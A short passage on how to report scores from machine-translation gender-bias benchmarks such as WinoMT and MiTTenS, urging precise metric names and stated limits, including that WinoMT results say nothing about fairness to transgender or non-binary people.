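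Readers often copy a score from a table without reading the limitations section, so the scope should be next to the number. A score named "masculine and feminine agreement" is harder to misread than one named "gender fairness". It also helps to rule out specific uses. Robinson and colleagues, for example, write that nobody should use MiTTenS alone to certify a translation system as free of potential harm. For WinoMT, a suitable description might be: "In 3,648 English sentences about a person called 'he' or 'she', the system gave the Italian noun the matching gender 85% of the time. These sentences include no other pronouns and no people identified as transgender, so the result is not evidence of fairness to transgender or non-binary people." The description should mention transgender people, even though many of them go by "he" or "she", because WinoMT's sentences contain no names or life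 histories and so can't show whether a system would still write "she" for a woman whose first name is usually a man's.
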